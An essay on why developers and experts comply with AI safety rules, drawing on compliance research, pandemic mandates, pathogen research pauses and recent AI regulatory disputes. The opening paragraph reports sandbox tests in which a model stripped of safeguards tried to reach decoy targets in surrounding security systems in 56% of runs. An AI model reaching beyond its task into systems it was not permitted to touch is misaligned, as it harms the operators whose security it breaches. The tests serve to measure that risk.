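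Developers can run the equivalent of Chrysler's test by switching off a safeguard in a sealed environment. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been attempting, along with decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Based on tests run after the attack, OpenAI also says the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented it. These simulations are the company's own and would persuade more sceptics if an outsider repeated them, but they are far more informative than a month without incidents while every safeguard is on.

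Such a test is more conclusive if the developer states in advance what it expects. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further testing showed they were unnecessary, but it didn't set a date or say what result would lead it to do so. It could have promised to complete a trial by May 2026, similar to the one Hong and colleagues ran in summer 2025, and to remove the protections if the model gave novices less than a stated amount of help.

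The size of the trial would also have needed to be set in advance. The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to exclude even a doubling of the odds of success, so a reassuring result from a trial that size should not have been enough. A larger trial would cost more, but both sides would know before it began which result would count against them.

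## What makes sceptical professionals comply

Some experts will remain unconvinced even by a warning that comes with a probability, published evidence and a date for a decision, and a mandatory measure has to bind them too. Researchers who study compliance have proposed several reasons why people obey rules they disagree with. Each reason applies only in some circumstances, so a government or developer that relies on the wrong one may get much less compliance than it expects.

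### Why people obey rules they dislike

*Trust as a catalyst* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides motives for complying into calculative motives, which depend on costs and benefits, and normative motives, which come from a person's values and view of the authority.

Fear of penalties is the simplest calculative motive. In the model that the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a person breaks a rule if doing so pays. Write *C* for the cost of complying, *p* for the chance that a breach leads to a penalty and *F* for the size of that penalty. Someone who cares only about money complies if

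*C* < *pF*.

Suppose that complying costs a developer 20 million dollars, as in the earlier example about capture, and that the regulator catches and fines 30% of offenders. To deter violations, the fine must exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67 million dollars. California's maximum of 1 million per violation is far too low for this developer. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, which would be 600 million for a company with sales of 20 billion. A small fine can still work if being caught also loses the developer money in other ways. If customers' reaction to the breach cost it 66 million dollars in profit, the Californian fine would be just enough.

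On this account, an expert's opinion of the rule hardly matters. She complies if the penalty is large and likely enough, but only in the parts of her work that an inspector can see.

A sense of duty can lead professionals to follow rules they doubt. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler separates two beliefs that might produce this duty: that the forbidden act is wrong, and that the authority is entitled to decide. An expert who thinks a rule is mistaken lacks the first belief but may hold the second, like a driver who waits at a red light on an empty road. Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported obeying the law more often, and their belief in that legitimacy mattered more than how likely they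 thought they were to be punished.

Peers can also enforce a rule. A security engineer may report a flaw on time because colleagues she respects would think less of her if she didn't. But the effect of peer pressure depends on what the peers believe. If most of her profession thinks a reporting form is pointless, she will lose no respect by filling it in carelessly.

According to Tyler's account of procedural fairness, people are more likely to accept an authority's right to decide if its officials let them speak, apply the rule evenly, give reasons and treat them with respect. That acceptance makes them more willing to obey even when the decision goes against them. A developer that lost an argument after a proper hearing should comply more fully than one that simply received the decision by letter.

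Criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research on fair treatment and compliance in 2017. They agreed that people who feel fairly treated say they obey more, but found little evidence that treating people more fairly makes them more obedient. The correlation may exist because law-abiding people have more pleasant encounters with officials.

| Account | What an expert who thinks the rule mistaken will do | Where it is likely to fail |
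|---|---|---|
| Fear of penalties | Obey if a breach would probably cost more | Work that inspectors can't see |
| Belief in the duty | Obey while arguing for a change, if she accepts the authority | Rules she thinks are dangerous, not just useless |
| Pressure from peers | Do what colleagues she respects do | Professions that share her doubts |
| Procedural fairness | Obey after a real hearing, even if she lost | Hearings that could not have changed the decision |

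### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, combined these accounts in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains the rule and tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, it suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

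The reasoning comes partly from game theory. If a firm and a regulator met only once, the firm would do best to evade and the regulator would do best to be strict. Since they meet repeatedly, each can reward the other's cooperation and punish a lack of it, which makes cooperation worthwhile for both. A regulator that started with punishment would lose the goodwill of firms that meant to comply, and might turn them into opponents. Firms that didn't mean to comply could ignore a regulator that used persuasion without the threat of punishment.

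An expert who thinks the rule is mistaken should therefore argue at the bottom of the pyramid and give way as the sanctions get heavier. She may also be right, and a regulator that starts by talking has a chance to find that out before it punishes anyone.

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested parts of this theory on managers who were used to running their own institutions. They interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes and compared the answers with inspectors' ratings. Fear of penalties explained little of the difference in compliance between homes. Homes improved more when inspectors had treated the managers as trustworthy. Most aspects of fair treatment did not predict later compliance, but whether managers had a say in the inspection did.

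The pyramid seems well suited to frontier AI, because a regulator would deal with the same few companies for years. But in June 2026 the United States had almost no options between the bottom and the top of the pyramid. Officials could ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 or force it to, and they went from asking to forcing within a day. Anthropic obeyed that evening, as the penalty account predicts, and protested publicly, as the fairness account predicts.

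### Obedience without much trust

The best evidence about how experts respond to drastic rules comes from the first wave of COVID-19. *Trust in COVID-19 policy among public health professionals in Israel* (Zohar, Negev et al., 2022) reports a May 2020 survey of 112 physicians, researchers and other specialists. The government had closed schools, banned gatherings and let the internal security service trace infected people through its surveillance system. On a scale from 1 to 5, the professionals' trust in the policy averaged 2.84, while their compliance with the guidelines on masks and distancing averaged 4.2.

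Trust was only weakly related to compliance. The correlation was 0.296, so differences in trust account for about 9% of the differences in compliance. Even the less trusting half averaged 4.05 on compliance, compared with 4.42 for the more trusting half. Trust was much more closely related to approval of the surveillance, with a correlation of 0.601, or about 36% of the differences. Officials can therefore get people to wear masks without much trust, but they need a lot more of it if they want experts to defend a contested measure in public.

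Professionals who had at least a moderate part in decisions trusted the policy more than the rest (3.12 compared with 2.76), but only 23% had been that involved. This is weak evidence that consulting experts wins their trust. When Zohar and colleagues divided their sample by level of trust, 78.6% of the less trusting half had little involvement, close to the 75% in the more trusting half. They also point out that the government may not have invited people who already distrusted it.

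A different Israeli study makes trust look more important. In a survey of 187 physicians in April and May 2020, those who trusted public institutions more also complied more with the health ministry's guidelines (summarised in Rotaru, Puia and colleagues, 2023, *Physicians’ Trust in Relevant Institutions during the COVID-19 Pandemic*). The two findings are compatible, since the other study also found a relationship, though a weak one.

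High compliance is good only if the rule is sound. In Tanzania, officials told health workers not to record COVID-19 as a diagnosis, and the workers wrote down pneumonia or another respiratory illness instead. Metta, Shayo and colleagues (2023) heard this from some of the 100 health professionals in their interviews and group discussions for *The role of trust in the implementation and uptake of COVID-19 response*. The workers distrusted the officials and knew the records were false, but they obeyed. Their obedience hid the information a government needs to notice its mistake.

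Like these professionals, an AI company's engineers may carry out an instruction that they privately consider wrong. Otherwise, the Israeli figures are a poor guide to how AI companies would respond. Wearing a mask is almost no burden to a physician, and her colleagues can see whether she does it, whereas delaying a frontier model may cost a company a fortune, and much of what a safety rule requires is done out of outsiders' sight. The physicians were also protecting themselves and their patients from a disease that they could observe in their own hospitals.

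### Trust without obedience

People can also trust an authority and still ignore its advice. In 2009 and 2010 the Israeli government urged the whole population to get vaccinated against H1N1 influenza and to collect gas masks in case of a chemical attack. Velan, Boyko and colleagues later telephoned 2,018 adults to ask what they had done and why (*Analysis of public responses to preparedness policies*, 2013).

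| | H1N1 vaccine | Gas masks |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the authorities meant to serve the public | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| Said they had complied | 21.9% | 56.1% |
| Actual national rate | about 13% | about 32% |
| Trusted the authorities, among those who had not complied | 58.6% | 57.9% |

The public judged the motives behind the two campaigns almost identically, so distrust can't explain why so many more people collected a mask than got vaccinated. Of those who skipped the vaccine, 60.9% gave a reason based on their own assessment of the risk, such as not feeling in danger, and only 16.5% mentioned distrust. People who hadn't collected a mask mostly hadn't got round to it.

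The study looked at members of the public rather than sceptical experts, and both campaigns were voluntary. It is therefore most useful for thinking about voluntary schemes, such as the federal reviews of frontier models set up by President Trump's order of 2 June. A company may fully trust the testers' motives and still decide that its own model doesn't need the test. Reassuring it about motives would then achieve nothing, so the government would have to show why this particular model needs testing or make the test mandatory.

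The table also casts doubt on the high compliance in the survey of public-health professionals, who reported their own behaviour. In the survey by Velan and colleagues, respondents said they had complied about 1.7 times as often as the population actually had, perhaps because they wanted to please the interviewer or because obedient people are more willing to answer surveys. A developer's statement that it follows its safety policy warrants the same caution.

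### England's care-home mandate

Vaccination records avoid some of the problems with self-reports. In June 2021 the British government announced that everyone who worked in an English care home for the elderly would need two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by 11 November. Most respondents to its consultation and the main trade union had opposed the rule. Workers who refused without a medical exemption would lose their jobs.

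In *Covid-19 vaccines as a condition of employment*, Girma and Paton used weekly figures from 148 English local authorities to study England's vaccine mandate for care home staff. They compared English care homes with other English social care, which the mandate didn't cover, and with care homes in Wales, which had no mandate. The unvaccinated share of English care home staff fell from about 16% just before the mandate's announcement to 4% after its deadline. They estimate that it would have fallen only to between 10% and 13% without the mandate.

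Part of this apparent success for penalties came from people leaving, because the vaccination rate rises when unvaccinated workers resign as well as when they get vaccinated. The mandate reduced the number of unvaccinated workers by an estimated 28,000 to 41,000. It also reduced total staff by 3 to 4%, or about 16,000 people just after the deadline. If nearly all the lost workers were unvaccinated, as Girma and Paton assume, departures account for roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of the fall in unvaccinated workers.

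Whether people complied or left depended on what other jobs they could get. In areas with high unemployment, the mandate raised vaccination more and reduced staffing less. In a place like Birmingham, where unemployment was almost twice the national average, the estimated loss of staff was about 1.4 percentage points smaller than in an average area. Some of those who stayed presumably still thought the rule was wrong but couldn't afford to quit.

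The mandate was meant to save residents' lives. Girma and Paton found no evidence that it did, although their estimates for deaths are much less certain than those for staffing. The government abolished the mandate in March 2022, but in June the homes still had about 2% fewer staff than before the mandate was announced.

American nursing homes fared better. According to *Association of State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates With Staff Vaccination Coverage*, state mandates raised vaccination without increasing reported staff shortages, with the largest gains where workers could not choose regular testing instead. *Measures to Prevent and Control COVID-19 in Skilled Nursing Facilities*, a review of many studies, likewise found increases of several percentage points with no notable effect on staffing. Measurement may explain part of the contrast, because a home can lose a few workers without reporting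 a shortage.

NBER's *The Effects of Employee Vaccine Mandates in Nursing Homes* reports that American homes that imposed their own mandates before September 2021 also had fewer COVID-19 deaths than homes that did not. Timing may explain why England saw no such benefit. The review cites a study of 15,042 nursing homes that linked higher staff vaccination to fewer deaths before the Omicron variant arrived in December 2021, but not afterwards. England's deadline came only weeks before Omicron. A mandate can therefore achieve compliance just as the danger changes and the measure stops working. Safeguards designed around one generation of AI models carry the same risk.

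Vaccination was a single act that a certificate could prove, whereas most duties on AI developers continue for as long as the model is in use, and an inspector can't confirm compliance at a glance. The finding about alternatives applies better to AI. A frontier developer can't easily leave the American or European market, so a government can expect it to stay and comply. But its users may be able to switch simply by downloading another model.

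### Virologists and the research pauses

Virologists resemble AI researchers more closely than care workers do, because the dispute is about their own research and they know more about it than the officials who regulate it. In January 2012, after the controversy over the bird flu experiments, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop work on making the H5N1 virus more transmissible in mammals, even though they had defended the research as safe and important. They promised a 60-day pause and extended it to about a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

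The influenza researchers also ended the pause themselves. *Nature* published an objection from Simon Wain-Hobson, who studies HIV at the Pasteur Institute. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports his complaint that the influenza researchers had initiated the restart and that the decision did not reflect the views of governments or funders. Peer pressure had worked only while the researchers themselves wanted a pause.

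In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. One group of scientists had called for such work to stop until someone had assessed the risks. Another group, which included the leaders of the bird flu experiments, replied that the research was safe and essential. The health department ended its pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each risky proposal.

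Only four proposals went through that review in seven years. In a separate survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create such enhanced pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein still infers that dozens of institutions were involved. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the research, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

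The definition left room for both problems. It covered work if someone could "reasonably anticipate" that it would produce a likely pandemic pathogen, so scientists and their funders had to judge in advance what an experiment would create. A virologist who thought her work was harmless could keep it out of the review without breaking any rule. AI developers have the same freedom when they decide whether their own model has reached a dangerous capability.

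The government later tried to remove that latitude. After an executive order in May 2025, NIH, the main American funder of medical research, said it would suspend or end support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Staff at its infectious-disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then shortened the list using their own judgement. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

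The full list of suspended awards included a lot of work that few people associate with pandemics. TAG, an advocacy group for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. The American Society for Microbiology led a protest letter that accepted the need to manage the risks but objected that the research was already under close scrutiny. Virologists had taken much the same position in *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 statement in which they agreed that some experiments are too dangerous to allow but disputed where the line should be.

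A stricter policy followed in July 2026. Institutions must now check all their life-sciences research for covered risks, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. If researchers can't tell what the rules forbid and could lose five years of funding by guessing wrong, they will probably avoid legitimate experiments as well.

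All these American rules relied on federal funding. Such funding gives a government great power over a university laboratory but almost none over an AI company with private investors, so a pause on frontier development would need a statute or an agreement between the companies.

### Who signed the European code

The AI industry has only a short record of compliance. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that turns the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models into practical steps. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act. By August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed. Meta refused, and the leading Chinese developers had not signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation.

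Some signatories were sceptics too. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. The calculative account predicts this when signing is easier than proving compliance another way. A signature is therefore evidence that a company expects to comply, but not that it believes in the rule.

Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act itself. The Act binds Meta anyway, so its refusal was a limited step. A year earlier, the company had withheld a new model from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation, which was closer to what the departing care workers did.

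Voluntary codes can also attract companies that want the reputation without the effort. The American chemical industry started Responsible Care after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. For years the programme had no independent checks and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had been reducing pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside it. The Act's fines back the European code, but the Commission could not impose them until August 2026, so the first year of signatures is weak evidence of how signatories behave.

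### An alleged breach in California

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law within weeks of it taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that risk level against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

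OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both strong cyber capabilities and the ability to act independently for long periods, and it did not think the model had that ability. It also conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI's reading may be correct. But the dispute shows a weakness in any law that holds a company to its own promises. The company writes the promises, interprets them and knows most about whether its model meets them. A developer that doubts the danger can make vague promises and then truthfully report that it has kept them. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, so a watchdog can do little more than damage the company's reputation.

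The duty to report incidents can also be read narrowly. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could have argued that this part of the law did not apply, and complied without telling the state about the most important incident of the year.

### Mythos 5.1 and the voluntary test

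Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before releasing it. The institute's tests had supplied the best independent evidence about the capabilities of Mythos Preview, so the lack of similar evidence for Mythos 5.1 mattered to anyone who wanted to check Anthropic's claims about it. British law does not require developers to submit their models.

Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a delay, worried about giving outsiders access, or thought its other testing was enough. The last would make it like the Israelis who trusted their health ministry and still skipped the vaccine. Anthropic asks governments for compulsory outside testing, yet it declined a voluntary test by a body it had worked with before. Sceptics can fairly treat this as a reason to doubt its sincerity. It is also a good argument for compulsory testing, because if even a company that favours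 testing skips a test when it has the choice, testers can't rely on goodwill.

Open refusal of an unwelcome measure is easy to notice, but two other responses are harder to detect and need different remedies.

| Response | What the authority sees | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A declined request or an open breach | A hearing, then a penalty, or a law if the request was voluntary |
| Compliance in form only | Complete and punctual paperwork | Outside access to the work, and protection for staff who report problems |
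| Switching to a less restricted model | Fewer complaints and fewer blocked requests | A narrower safeguard, or quick approval for legitimate users |

### When safeguards drive users away

A user who finds a developer's safeguards unreasonable has little reason to argue, because she can use another model. Tyler's account suggests that she would put up with more restrictions if the developer explained each refusal and offered an appeal. But a security tester on an urgent job may not have time to appeal, however fair the process is.

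Small error rates matter more than they appear to, because models increasingly carry out long tasks. Suppose a safeguard blocks 2% of harmless steps and one block stops the task. If the errors are independent, a harmless 40-step task has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of finishing. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to 96%. Errors are probably more common in security work, because it looks most like an attack, so security testers would be blocked more often than this average while most other customers would notice nothing.

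Many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, which gave them a motive to switch, but their complaints don't show how many left. A developer could misread its own records, because blocked requests would fall whether attackers gave up or legitimate testers moved elsewhere.

Switching can also make the original danger worse. If a tester moves to a model she runs on her own computer and discovers a new way to attack hospital software, the developer won't see it in its logs and can't warn anyone. Attackers can switch just as easily, so the safeguard may mainly restrict the customers who were loyal or patient enough to stay.

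How many users leave probably depends on their alternatives, as it did in the care homes. Users will tolerate more interruptions on a task that only a frontier model can do, such as building a complete exploit for a hardened browser. Fort's experiments suggest that small public models, used within a good system, are often adequate for finding ordinary flaws. As open models improve, users may leave because of an unchanged safeguard that they accepted a few months earlier.

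A developer can keep more legitimate users by giving vetted professionals a less restricted version of its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. But such exceptions can weaken a mandate. In the American nursing homes, mandates that let workers take tests instead of the vaccine raised vaccination by less than mandates without that option. The developer has to weigh the risk of approving the wrong person against the risk from testers who would otherwise do the same work on a model with no safeguards. To compare these risks, it needs to ask former customers why they left and which model they use now.
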